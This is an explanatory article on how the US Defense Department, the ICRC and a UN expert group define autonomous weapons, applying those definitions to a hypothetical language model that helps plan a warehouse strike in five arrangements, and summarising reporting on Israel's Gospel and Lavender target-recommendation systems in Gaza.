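# Function-based definitions of autonomous weapons and general-purpose AI models

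## How targets are chosen and how autonomy in weapons is defined

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives the Phalanx, a radar-guided US Navy gun that entered service in 1980, as the best-known example. It searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires on them without an operator's input. Such weapons have mostly operated where there are few civilians, but better sensors and software now let them look for more kinds of target in more crowded places. Governments have debated limits on them at the United Nations since 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

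Most definitions in that debate are function-based, meaning that they classify a system as autonomous by the tasks it performs without human intervention, regardless of its technology. Armed forces now also use large language models, which produce text in response to written instructions, to help staff find and rank targets and plan attacks. A person still approves the strike, and the model does not fire the weapon. Some critics think a definition based on selecting and engaging targets therefore misses the stage at which machines now influence who is killed. Others reply that advice is not a weapon and that other rules already govern the people who act on it.

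### From suspicion to strike

Suppose an intelligence analyst suspects that a warehouse on the edge of a town holds artillery shells. Under NATO doctrine, as Sari describes it, that suspicion goes through a series of checks and lists, called the targeting cycle, before anyone attacks.

The North Atlantic Council, the political body where NATO's member states sit, first decides which sets of targets the force may consider. In this example, it allows ammunition stores. The commander then issues guidance on what the campaign should achieve. Analysts look for targets that fit the guidance, and one of them finds an ammunition warehouse. They record its location, appearance and function, then assess how much it matters to the enemy's operations. If the file is good enough, the warehouse goes on the Candidate Target List. It is now a candidate target, meaning that someone has proposed attacking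 it but nobody has approved the attack.

The next step is a quality check of whether the intelligence is accurate and current and its sources are credible. In a validation review, reviewers then consider the law, asking whether the building is a military objective and whether an attack would comply with the rules of engagement, the force's own orders on when it may shoot. Depending on their answer, the warehouse goes on the Joint Target List, a Restricted Target List or the No-Strike List. If it can still be attacked, planners look for a suitable weapon, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, and rank the warehouse against other targets. Sensitive targets require a further decision at strategic or national level. Once approved, the warehouse goes on the Joint Prioritized Target List, which headquarters sends to the command that will carry out the attack.

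Before releasing a weapon, the aircrew must still be satisfied that the building in front of them is the one on the list, a judgment called positive identification. Analysts then assess the damage, and their findings inform the next round of targeting.

All this takes time, so if lorries start carrying the shells away at dusk, the force can switch to dynamic targeting, which applies the same criteria in a shorter, less formal way. According to US joint doctrine, which Sari quotes, staff might not describe such targets in as much detail before the attack.

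Sari concludes that target selection gradually narrows a pool of candidates rather than happening in a single moment, and that a machine could in principle take over any step. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, anyone who plans an attack or decides to launch one must take every feasible step to check that the target is a military objective. This duty applies whether the information came from a scout, a satellite or a computer, and those who would exclude advisory software from weapons definitions rely heavily on it.

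### Software that advises

A decision-support system describes a situation, predicts what will happen or recommends an action, but leaves the decision to a person. For an officer considering an attack on a warehouse, it might report that twelve lorries called there last week, all at night; predict that the shells inside will probably be moved within two days; or recommend attacking tonight and putting the building third on the target list. The officer has to work out what follows from a description, but may have little to do with a recommendation except accept or reject it.

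Sari finds such software in use at every stage of the cycle, though no existing system automates the whole of it. Some tools inform the operator's decision but leave a real choice, while others may reduce the operator's role to "one of confirmation". One risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Experiments are needed to measure how strong this bias is among people deciding whether to use force. Another risk is rubber-stamping, which means approving a recommendation without a check that could have changed the result.

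Sari draws a sharp legal line between advisory software and weapons. A decision-support system produces assessments, and at least one layer of human decision separates those from any physical effect. An autonomous weapon applies the force itself, so the law on weapons covers it. Sari notes that a 2026 doctoral thesis by Mustafa Can Sati takes a different view of where the line falls.

Many of the older tools do one job. Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme, applies computer vision to video and satellite images to detect, classify and track objects. A purpose-built classifier of this sort assigns a picture a label from a list that its builders fixed in advance, such as lorry, tank or building, usually with a confidence score. The builders can test it on thousands of pictures whose correct labels they know, and count the mistakes. Because it can only return labels from that list,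 it cannot do other tasks, such as drafting an order to destroy a lorry it has identified.

A general-purpose model has no such list. Its developers train it on a very large amount of text, and often images, then train it further to follow instructions. The user sets the task in ordinary words at the time of use. An officer could paste in forty intelligence reports and ask for a summary of everything in them about the warehouse. The officer could then ask the model to rank the warehouse against nine other sites, and after that to draft a course of action, a plan the staff offers the commander as one option among several.

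The model can also call other software. It writes a request in a fixed format, for example for a map search or a calculation of blast effects. A surrounding program runs the request and returns the result, which the model uses in its next step. The model can stay the same across all of these jobs, while only the instructions, documents and connections to other programs change.

It is harder to say what a general-purpose model is for, and so what to test. The AI principles that the US Defense Department adopted in 2020 require its AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to undergo testing within them. A classifier that only identifies lorries meets the first requirement almost automatically. For a general-purpose model, someone has to list the permitted uses and make sure that busy staff officers keep to them.

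### Three definitions

The U.S. Department of Defense defines autonomous weapon systems in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a policy for its own forces that it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, set out its understanding of the term in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper it published in October 2025 and reissued in 2026. The ICRC has no authority over any army, but it says several states share its understanding.

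The United Nations text comes from a Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting particular kinds of arms. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised the draft as the talks went on. Sari quotes the version of 5 June 2026.

| Text | What the weapon does | Whose intervention is missing | Advisory software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
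| U.S. Department of Defense, 2023 | "can select and engage targets" once activated | "without further intervention by an operator" | Outside the directive if it is not a weapon system |
| ICRC, 2025, reissued 2026 | "select and engage" one or more targets, where "engage" means apply force | "without human intervention" | Outside the scope of the paper |
| UN chair's draft, 5 June 2026, from Sari | "can identify, select, and engage a target" | That of the person "operating the system" | No mention; the system must include a weapon |

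The wordings look nearly alike, and for most weapons they give the same answer. The differences lie in small words.

The American text and the UN draft define autonomy by the lack of intervention from the weapon's operator. An analyst who put the warehouse on a list two days earlier does not operate the missile, so putting it there does not obviously count as intervention. The Red Cross text uses the broader-sounding phrase "human intervention", which the ICRC explains by describing how such a weapon works. After a person activates it, the weapon applies force when its sensor readings match a generalised "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will strike, or when, or where. By this test, a munition that circles the district and dives on anything shaped like an ammunition lorry is autonomous,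 while a missile that flies to the warehouse's coordinates is not.

The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons because the victim sets them off, whereas Directive 3000.09 does not apply to mines.

The UN draft adds the verb "identify". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair's team put the word back for the 2026 talks, along with a new subparagraph meant to calm fears that it would narrow the text. If a weapon must identify, select and engage targets to meet the definition, one that only selects and engages them falls outside it. Sari doubts that the definition can depend so heavily on a list of verbs, because people help to identify and select targets even when a weapon is truly autonomous, by choosing the category of target. Sari would look instead at how the operator and system divide the work. People also disagree about what "select" covers.

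For software outside the weapon, the most important wording may be the phrase describing how the parts fit together. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. During the last week of talks, the chair proposed components that "operate together" instead. In the transcript of the debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel's delegate welcomed the change, saying the old phrase was ambiguous and potentially broad. South Africa's delegate welcomed it for nearly the opposite reason, saying the new words would cover functions that a weapon carries out as part of a wider set of systems. The two governments might therefore disagree about cases such as a ranking program on a headquarters server that is connected to a drone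 by a data link.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the chair's remarks to a later meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) said that 128 states agreed. The adopted paragraph is newer than the June draft but keeps its basic design. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had already supported that design in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), where it called the July version a "workable and principled definition" and asked states to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

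Shortly before the adoption, the chair put on record how the group understood the paragraph, in a statement preserved in a United Nations transcript. The chair said the definition depends on what a system is capable of doing, not on its primary function or the purpose for which it was designed. The group had considered proposals to use those criteria and rejected them. The chair also explained that a system falls outside the definition when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or specific group of targets. The definition still covers a system that picks the objects to attack within a category when those people have set only the category.

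Three days earlier, Norway's delegate had told United Nations colleagues that one enemy vehicle with a known licence plate, for example, is a specific target and a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group, but enemy vehicles in general are neither. Norway wanted the exclusion to apply only if the people in charge had also settled the circumstances of the engagement. Israel objected that the essential question was "who determines the target to be engaged", and that once people had determined the target, they had made the critical judgment. Singapore pointed out that nobody can fix the exact circumstances of an attack in advance, because the weather can change and the enemy can react.

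Israel's reading bears on language models. If choosing the target is what counts, it matters whether an officer who approves the third building on a machine's list has determined that target or only agreed to it. The delegates were arguing about missiles and drones, and none of them addressed this case in that exchange.

### The American categories and the "loop"

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by which decisions they leave to the operator. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A "fire and forget" missile launched at the warehouse is semi-autonomous, although it steers itself for the last part of its flight. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not, because selecting a category is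 not enough, as in the UN paragraph.

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritize selected targets and time the shot, provided that the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets. Apart from timing the shot, these functions are close to those of targeting software at a headquarters. The directive evidently covers machines that propose targets, at least inside weapons, and does not classify proposing targets as autonomy.

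An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that selects and engages targets without waiting for human approval but is designed to let an operator stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Close-in guns that defend ships against missiles are the standard example. Some of these defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review that the directive requires for most other autonomous weapons.

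The Congressional Research Service matches these categories to three common phrases. A human is "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" with supervised autonomous weapons, and "out of the loop" with other autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, although these phrases have contributed to a belief that US policy does. The Research Service also notes that, contrary to a number of news reports, US policy does not ban lethal autonomous weapons.

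The directive requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term, with no single level of judgment that suits every weapon and situation. A commander who decides where, when and why to release an autonomous weapon is exercising this judgment, even if nobody controls the weapon manually or looks at the individual target.

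This requirement applies to weapon systems. The directive excludes other autonomous systems, which would normally include software on a headquarters server. The boundary is slightly blurred because military doctrine, as Sari summarizes it, treats any equipment a weapon directly needs to work as part of the weapon system, including computers and communications links. A program that passes coordinates straight to a launcher might therefore count as part of a weapon system, but one that prints a ranked list for a meeting plainly does not.

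### Why the drafters tested function

A definition based on technology, such as one that named neural networks, would have needed revision with each new method and would have missed old weapons that raise the same problem. In den Bosch told the United Nations meeting that the group's text "seeks to withstand the test of time". The ICRC stresses that an autonomous weapon may be rudimentary and need not use AI. Its concern is that the user does not choose the particular person or object that the weapon will strike, which can happen with a simple sensor as well as a sophisticated one. The Congressional Research Service observes that the American definitions also rest mainly on the operator's role, not on how advanced the weapon is.

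Defining autonomous weapons by capability rather than design purpose also prevents manufacturers from avoiding the definition by labelling a weapon an assistant when the weapon can find and strike targets alone.

Applying a test of function requires drawing a boundary around the system and listing what the system does inside it. Both are easy for the Phalanx, because its gun, radar and computer sit on one mount and their functions stay the same. Both are harder for a general-purpose model, which may serve a dozen offices at once and whose tasks change with each instruction. It usually contributes to a strike by producing text that somebody reads before deciding.

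If a person approves the strike, can a definition based on selecting and engaging targets without human intervention cover an AI model's advice? Or should that advice be left to the rules on verifying targets and on command, even when the person approves the strike without scrutinizing it?

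## One imagined strike planned five ways with a language model

Suppose the headquarters planning the strike on the suspected ammunition warehouse has one general-purpose model and can give it a little of the planning or nearly all of it. Its analysts hold forty intelligence reports on the building. Thirty-nine fit the suspicion, including satellite pictures of a guarded gate, an intercepted call about fuses and a count of lorries arriving at night. The fortieth is a short note from a lorry driver saying that the shells left on Sunday and that the town now keeps flour there. If the driver is right, the warehouse is probably no longer a military objective, and bombing it would mean attacking a civilian building.

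The model, the reports and the building are the same in all five versions below. The versions differ only in the request and in what happens to the answer.

### From a summary to a countdown

In the version that relies least on the model, an analyst asks it to summarize the forty reports in one page. The analyst uses the summary to write the target file, which then goes through quality control, legal validation and approval as usual. The summary may mention the driver in only half a sentence, or omit the note. A careful analyst could still find the note in the original reports, which are in the folder.

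In the ranking version, staff give the model files on ten sites and the commander's guidance, and ask it to rank the sites by importance. The model ranks the warehouse second. Staff only have time to work up three files before the next targeting meeting, so they check the top three thoroughly. They never open the other seven files, so no person decides to reject those sites.

The staff have much less to do when they receive a single proposal. It is one page that names the warehouse, recommends striking it with a guided bomb at two in the morning, and includes a short legal note saying that the building is a military objective and that few civilians will be near it at that hour. An officer can approve the proposal, reject it or ask for more. If the officer approves it, an aircrew receives the order.

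In the batch plan, the model drafts attacks on thirty sites in the district, with a time and a drone for each. The warehouse is number seventeen on the list. The commander approves the plan as a whole. The model then sends each drone its task and reassigns tasks when a drone breaks down or fog sets in.

With a countdown, the model picks the warehouse, assigns a drone and puts a notice on an officer's screen. If the officer does not object within ten minutes, the drone attacks without needing anyone's approval.

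None of the three definitions mentions arrangements like these, so the classifications in the table are interpretations of the definitions' wording. The UN column uses the draft of 5 June 2026.

| Arrangement | Directive 3000.09 | ICRC | UN draft | Where the wording is unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Summary | Model outside the directive | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Nowhere that matters |
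| 2. Ranking | Model outside the directive | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Whether "select" includes deciding which files people open |
| 3. Single proposal | Model outside the directive; guided bomb semi-autonomous | Not autonomous, because a person decides | Probably not autonomous | Whether a quick approval "determines" the target; whether the model is a "functionally integrated" component |
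| 4. Batch plan | Semi-autonomous if an operator selected all thirty sites; autonomous if the model can add others | Not autonomous if a person chose each site; otherwise probably autonomous | Excluded if people determined all thirty sites; otherwise probably autonomous | Who the "operator" is; whether approving a list means selecting what is on it; whether model and drones form one system |
| 5. Countdown | Autonomous, operator-supervised, if model and drone form one weapon system | Probably autonomous | Probably autonomous | Whether silence can "determine" a target; whether written reports can do the job of sensors |

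Summaries and rankings are easy to classify, since the model produces text for people to read and no weapon receives instructions from it. A single proposal is nearly as easy to classify if the officer's approval only records a decision that others then carry out. It is harder if the approval button sends the coordinates straight to the bomb, because the model and the bomb then look more like parts of one machine with a person in the middle.

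In the June UN draft, whether the model and the drones are parts of one machine depends on the phrase "functionally integrated technological components". Unlike the December 2025 text by the GGE on LAWS, the draft applies "functionally integrated" only to the components, and it does not specify what they must be integrated with. The drones in the batch plan flew before the headquarters had the model, and a staff officer could still task them by hand, which suggests that the model is not part of them. On the night of the attack, though, no drone moves until the model sends it a message. French doctrine, which Sari quotes, describes a weapons system as interconnected equipment linked by "functional dependencies", and that would probably include the model. The wording from the later UN talks, "operate together", would probably include it too.

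In the batch plan, one line of the instructions can change the classification. Thirty named buildings are a specific group of targets, so the UN draft's exclusion applies if people determined them. If the commander also lets the model replace any site that turns out to be empty with another ammunition store in the district, people have fixed only a category for those replacements, and the exclusion no longer applies to them. It is also unclear who the operator is under the directive, which, as Sari notes, defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. The commander who approves thirty sites does not obviously operate a drone, and once the model is sending the tasks, it is hard to say who does.

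The countdown looks autonomous under all three texts, because having a chance to object does not amount to intervening. The ICRC counts guns that defend ships as autonomous even though almost all of them have a human supervisor who can cancel an attack. Its account of sensors matching a target profile fits the warehouse poorly, because the drone flies to a fixed point chosen from written reports. The ICRC does not treat a weapon as autonomous merely because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target that someone has already defined. The drone alone would therefore not count, but the drone and model together probably would.

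The word "identify" in the UN draft raises a similar problem. Sari finds that delegates use it in at least five senses, from detecting an object with a sensor to deciding that it is legally a military objective. A model that reads reports and concludes that a certain building is an ammunition store is identifying it in something close to the legal sense, though it detects nothing with a sensor.

### Who verifies the warehouse

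In the gradual narrowing of candidates that Sari describes, people or machines gather information about buildings and choose which ones to take forward. They do both repeatedly, so there is no single moment at which a machine takes over.

Sari breaks the legal duty to verify a target into four elements. The first is gathering information about the building and its surroundings. The second is judging how reliable that information is, which the US Defense Department's law of war manual puts first among the feasible precautions. The third is legal characterisation, which means deciding whether the facts make the building a military objective. The last is identifying the individual target, confirming that the building about to be hit is the one that passed the other checks.

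Two features of this duty matter in the flour example. The duty applies to the particular warehouse, so knowing that ammunition stores in general are lawful targets does not satisfy it. It also lasts until the attack. Sari reports that under the Danish and Norwegian military manuals, a place on an approved target list is not enough by itself, and the intelligence must still be current. A commander who approved the batch plan on Friday cannot simply rely on that approval on Monday if the shells left on Sunday.

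The duty requires effort, so an attacker who checks properly and is still wrong has not necessarily broken it. Countries differ on how sure the attacker must be. Britain gives a target the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is substantial, Norway asks whether it is more likely than not a lawful target, and France and Spain want reasonable certainty. Sari thinks a fixed threshold is a mistake, because the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and the danger of misidentification.

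Sari uses two Israeli weapons to show how people and machines might share the four elements. The Harpy circles over an area, searches for radar signals and dives on a radar whose signals match its stored library. People settle the legal question before launch by deciding that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives. The weapon collects the signals, assesses how well they match and selects the individual radar. The second example is based on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb with software that learns what types of target look like. Sari imagines sending it to search for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns and to choose among those it finds. The machine's share is larger and less certain here because it relies on learned visual features as proxies for the legally relevant facts.

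Applied to the warehouse, the same four elements divide as follows.

| Arrangement | Gathering information | Judging its reliability | Legal characterisation | Identifying the individual target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Summary | People and sensors collect it; the model condenses it | Analyst and quality-control staff | Validation reviewers | Aircrew |
| 2. Ranking | The model draws on ten files; people reread three | The model for all ten, then staff for the top three | Reviewers, for the top three | Aircrew |
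| 3. Single proposal | The model | The model, unless the officer asks for the sources | The model drafts it; the officer adopts or rejects it | Aircrew |
| 4. Batch plan | The model | The model, unless someone opens the file on site seventeen | The model drafts thirty notes; the commander approves them together | Model and drone |
| 5. Countdown | The model | The model | The model, unless the officer steps in | Model and drone |

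The Harpy does the last part of the work, after people have decided what it may attack. The language model in a headquarters does the first part, gathering and weighing the information, and the aircrew make the final visual check. That check would not reveal the flour, because the crew can confirm from the air that this is the building on the list but cannot see through its roof. In the single proposal, people therefore keep the element of verification least likely to catch the mistake, and the definitions still classify the arrangement as human selection.

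Whether the law of war permits such a quick approval may depend on how much time the officer has. Sari argues that nothing in Article 57 reserves any of the four elements for humans, and that a sufficiently good system could in some circumstances perform all of them. But the article requires attackers to do everything feasible, so if people can do a check with more confidence than the machine, they must do it, other things being equal. Forty reports take perhaps an hour to read. On this interpretation, if the strike can wait that long, an officer who approves the page without asking for any sources has probably not done everything feasible. If lorries are already loading at the gate, less is feasible, and the same quick approval is easier to defend.

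The ICRC is stricter, accepting that machines can carry out technical tasks but holding that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. On this view, an officer may read the model's legal note but must reach the conclusion personally. Sari objects that technical and legal work are hard to separate, because deciding whether a signal or a picture matches a target profile involves both. Sari and the ICRC disagree about what a machine may do, but both would fault an officer who had time to check and did not.

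### Do the definitions fail?

One criticism of the definitions is that they cover only weapons. The model that writes the single proposal can determine which building is struck, but it falls outside all three texts because it cannot itself strike anything. In a 2024 doctoral thesis that Sari cites, Yasmin Afina similarly argues that the focus on lethal autonomous weapons is too narrow when other uses of AI in targeting raise as many legal questions.

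Defenders reply that the narrow scope is deliberate, and the drafting history supports them. In 2021 the chair of the UN expert group wrote that a weapon with autonomy only in functions other than selecting and engaging targets was not an autonomous weapon. The group's draft of August 2024 was wider. According to Sari, it included systems that could identify, select and engage a target "or support the accomplishment of these tasks", which might have covered much advisory software. The next version, in November, dropped those words. A narrow text is also sensible because weapons law bans weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military objective, and it is hard to know what that ban would mean for a one-page summary. The ICRC says in its published answers on military AI that software feeding a weapon is not an autonomous weapon where a human makes the decision. It has made sixteen separate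 preliminary recommendations for decision-support systems, which include training users about automation bias and making sure they can really challenge the system's output.

This reply is sound but incomplete, because a narrow definition leaves everything else to other rules, and the sixteen recommendations are not binding. The weapons themselves are hardly better covered. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that a conference in November left open whether future measures would be legally binding, after opposition from the United States, Russia and other big arms producers. Extending the UN definition to advice would, for now, move advice from one set of non-binding texts to another. The law on verifying targets, by contrast, already applies to all five arrangements.

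Another worry is that the drafters assumed a machine like the Phalanx, whose builders fix its task. The headquarters model could write summaries in March and task drones in June without being changed, so a reviewer who cleared it in March would have examined only its use for summaries. The ICRC says that a weapon must be capable of lawful use in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. For a general-purpose model, someone has to decide what counts as normal, and that decision may be out of date a week later.

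The best answer here is that the definitions do not depend on the task a system was built for. At the United Nations, Nigeria's delegate praised the group's wording as functional and technologically neutral. Once someone connects the model to the drones and lets it choose among buildings, the combination meets the definition, whatever purpose the model was advertised for. The problem predates language models. According to Sari, the maker of the SPICE-250 bomb leaves it to the customer's policy and rules of engagement whether the bomb may attack something else when it cannot find its assigned target, so the operator can already change how much of the target selection is left to the machine.

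So the complaint about fixed tasks is a stronger objection to testing and legal review, which happen on a particular date, than to the definitions. A test of what a system "can" do suits a gun, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which can do nearly anything its connections allow. If the link to the drones exists but an administrator has switched it off, none of the three texts settles whether the system is capable of attacking.

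The definitions also treat human intervention as all or nothing. When an officer approves thirty proposals one by one in a minute, none of those attacks counts as autonomous. But a system does count as autonomous if an officer spends the whole ten minutes of a countdown reading about the warehouse, finds nothing wrong and lets the attack go ahead, even though this officer exercised far more judgment than the first.

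The yes-or-no test is more defensible than this comparison suggests. If the officer steps away or the screen freezes, the strike goes ahead under the countdown but not under the single proposal, which is a good reason to put the two arrangements in different classes. The classification also only decides which rules apply, and the rules themselves can deal in degrees. The UN draft calls for human judgment and control at a level that suits the circumstances and the weapon. But this requirement covers only systems that meet the definition. The thirty quick approvals fall outside it, and the only graduated rule left for them is the duty to do everything feasible. Some researchers have tried to quantify the human share of a decision, which would at least allow comparisons.

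Several governments pointed out this gap during the UN talks. If "select" means giving final approval, they argued, a person who rubber-stamps whatever the machine proposes would keep the whole system out of the definition. Sari calls the concern valid and would prefer to delete "identify" and read "select" broadly, so that it covers identifying targets as well as choosing them. This would help with the batch plan, where the model does all the identifying and also sends the drones. It would help less with the single proposal, because Sari still requires the system to apply force itself.

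The argument that fits language models best is about how options are narrowed earlier in the process. If selection is a long process of discarding candidates, it is odd to look for human involvement mainly at the end. The ranking eliminated seven sites before anyone looked. In the summary, the model may have left out the driver's note, which was the only reason for doubt, although people made every later decision. In both cases, people chose freely among the options and facts that remained.

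The reply is that a test of influence would count almost everything as an autonomous weapon. An old map that marks the warehouse as a barracks influences the strike, and so does a captain who leaves one of four options off a slide, but neither is a weapon. The UN draft also supports the reply, since it allows a weapon to be autonomous even when people have chosen the category of target. If narrowing the targets early doesn't count as making the final choice when people do it, it shouldn't count when a machine does it.

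This seems right as an objection to stretching the definition of a weapon, but the comparison with the captain also helps the critics, because Article 57 binds planners too. Britain's manual, as Sari quotes it, extends responsibility for precautions from commanders-in-chief and their planning staff down to single soldiers who fire on their own initiative. The test is whether the person has any discretion over how the attack is carried out. The captain therefore has a legal duty to mention the flour. When the model takes over the slide, it takes over the captain's discretion, but the duty falls on whoever is left, who may be one officer with thirty pages to approve. The law still binds a person, as the defenders say, but it binds fewer people, and each has more to check.

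Finally, critics can say that applying the definitions to each part separately misses what the parts do together. In the batch plan, the drone flies to a point it was given, which is ordinary navigation, the model writes plans and messages, and the commander approves. Each part looks unremarkable, yet together they can destroy a flour store that no human has considered for more than a second. Ingvild Bode, whose 2025 policy brief Sari cites, argues that agency in such cases lies in the relations between people and machines, so studying either in isolation will mislead.

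The UN text partly resolves this. Sari points out that its wording allows the autonomous functions to sit in a component that is not itself a weapon, so a simple drone commanded by a clever planner can qualify. But this holds only if the planner counts as functionally integrated, which is the vaguest wording in the draft. The law on attacks avoids this problem because it applies to the attack and to what the people behind it did to check the target. However, it is usually applied after the attack, while a definition that includes the planner would let a legal reviewer stop the arrangement before anyone used it.

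### Judging the particular system

If the answers vary this much between arrangements, it may be a mistake to ask about "military AI" at all. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue against criticising or regulating it as a single thing. They quote the defence analyst Paul Scharre's comparison of AI with electricity, a general-purpose technology with many applications, and list many military uses, from choosing targets to refuelling aircraft and answering email. The dangers differ between uses. For a drone that finishes its attack alone after losing its radio link, they worry mostly about reliability. For software that nominates targets, they also worry that people may hand over the decision about who lives and dies, or accept a recommendation because of how the screen presents it.

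Wood and colleagues also note that an intelligence tool and a target-nominating tool can make exactly the same mistake, and that only the importance of the output differs. If a model overlooks the driver's note, the error matters little when an analyst is going to read the folder anyway, but a great deal when a drone is ready to strike.

Their examples of office software show how much the task matters even when the technology is similar. GAMECHANGER, a US Defense Department tool, uses a language model mainly to find passages in the department's many policy documents. Wood and colleagues think this raises few concerns, because the tool retrieves text and writes little of its own. They are much more worried about general assistants that draft and analyse. A model may replace a legal term with one that means nearly the same in ordinary speech but something different in law. In the legal note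 on the warehouse, for example, it could replace "military objective" with "of military interest", which also describes many buildings that armies may not lawfully bomb.

This case for precision supports keeping weapons and advice apart. If a summariser and an armed drone have different faults, a single rule for both is likely to be bad for at least one of them, and Wood and colleagues warn that lumping them together could produce unworkable regulation. But the argument does not justify every existing category. Their survey mostly sorts systems by the job each one does, and they concede in a footnote that a system of another kind may contain a language model, which complicates this sorting. For reasons of length, they also leave out the particular circumstances in which armies use each system, though they say these usually matter more than the system itself.

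In the warehouse example, those circumstances account for all the differences. "A large language model" describes all five arrangements equally well, so it is hardly more informative than "AI". A useful description would cover what the model may read, which weapons or programs it can send commands to, whether it may replace one target with another, what the approving officer sees and for how long, and what happens if the officer does nothing. An administrator could turn the single proposal into the countdown by changing the last of these, perhaps with one setting, and the description a reviewer had approved would then be wrong.

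## Target-recommendation systems in Gaza

Armed forces rarely disclose how long an officer looks at a machine's proposal before approving it. Israel's bombing of Gaza, which began in October 2023 after Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel, is a partial exception. Several Israeli intelligence officers have anonymously described how they worked with three programs. The Gospel proposes buildings to attack, Lavender rates how likely people are to be militants, and "Where's Daddy?" alerts staff when someone they are tracking goes home. None of the three is a language model. The Israeli military confirms that the first two exist but disputes much of what the officers said about their use.

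### From a score to a strike

*The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (Israel Defense Forces [IDF], 2024) describes the Gospel as a tool that combines separate data sets and suggests which buildings or other objects an analyst should look into. The IDF first used it in an operation in 2021. Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said it then produced 100 new targets a day, whereas staff had previously sometimes produced 50 a year in Gaza.

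Kochavi's figures appear in *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine, which interviewed seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They said the Gospel's recommended targets include private homes where suspected militants live. Each target file includes an estimate of how many civilians an attack on the home would kill. When the general order was "Collateral Damage 5", staff could attack any target with an estimate of five civilian deaths or fewer. A person looked at each target before the attack, but one former officer said this need not take long, and another source said staff worked through a checklist and had no time to study a target in depth.

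+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), published that April with the Hebrew outlet Local Call, relies on six intelligence officers who served in the war and had used AI to generate targets. They said that the Lavender program gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be an active militant. Its builders fed it information about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and it looks for the same features in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of features such a machine could use, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Officers choose the score above which a person becomes a candidate target.

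Human Rights Watch (2024), which assessed the tools, believes that Lavender or a closely related tool uses "positive unlabeled learning". In this method, the training data label some examples of suspected militants and leave everybody else unlabelled. The program therefore learns the traits of suspected militants without a set of confirmed civilians to compare them with, and someone who resembles a militant for innocent reasons can get a high score. The officers said this happened to police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who had the same name and nickname as a militant. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included civil defence workers, which would have raised the scores of people who communicate in similar ways.

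At first, officers checked Lavender's proposals and used them only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, according to the sources, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. For a target listed as a junior militant, the only remaining identity check was whether the person was a man, since the military wings have no women. B., a senior officer, said it does not take long to tell a male voice from a female one.

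Staff then entered names into "Where's Daddy?" and similar programs, which follow thousands of people at once and send an alert when one of them enters the family home. A targeting officer marked the house for bombing. Other software estimated how many civilians were inside, and staff compared the estimate with the number they were allowed to kill. Three of the sources said that the army used only unguided bombs against junior militants, to save the expensive ones. The unguided bombs usually destroyed the whole house. One source said that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

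### The 37,000 names and the 20 seconds

The best-known figures from the Lavender investigation rest on different amounts of testimony.

| Figure | Who gave it | Qualification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 37,000 people marked | Four of the six officers | B. called this the peak, and the total changed with the cut-off score |
| 20 seconds per check | B. | He was describing his own practice |
| About 10 percent wrong | Several sources, including B. | The army's estimate from several hundred names |
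| Up to 15 or 20 civilians per junior militant | Two sources, who gave different limits | B. said that the limit fell to five and later rose again |

At 20 seconds each, one reviewer could have checked all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days, and a small team could have done it in a few days. A rule that a human must approve every name would hardly have slowed the army down if each approval took 20 seconds.

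The sum does not show that anyone checked all 37,000 names this way, that 20 seconds was the usual time, or that the army attacked all of those people. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Human Rights Watch (2026) writes that officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, but the figure comes from one man. It also covers only the identity check, and B. said that an assessment of expected civilian deaths still had to follow.

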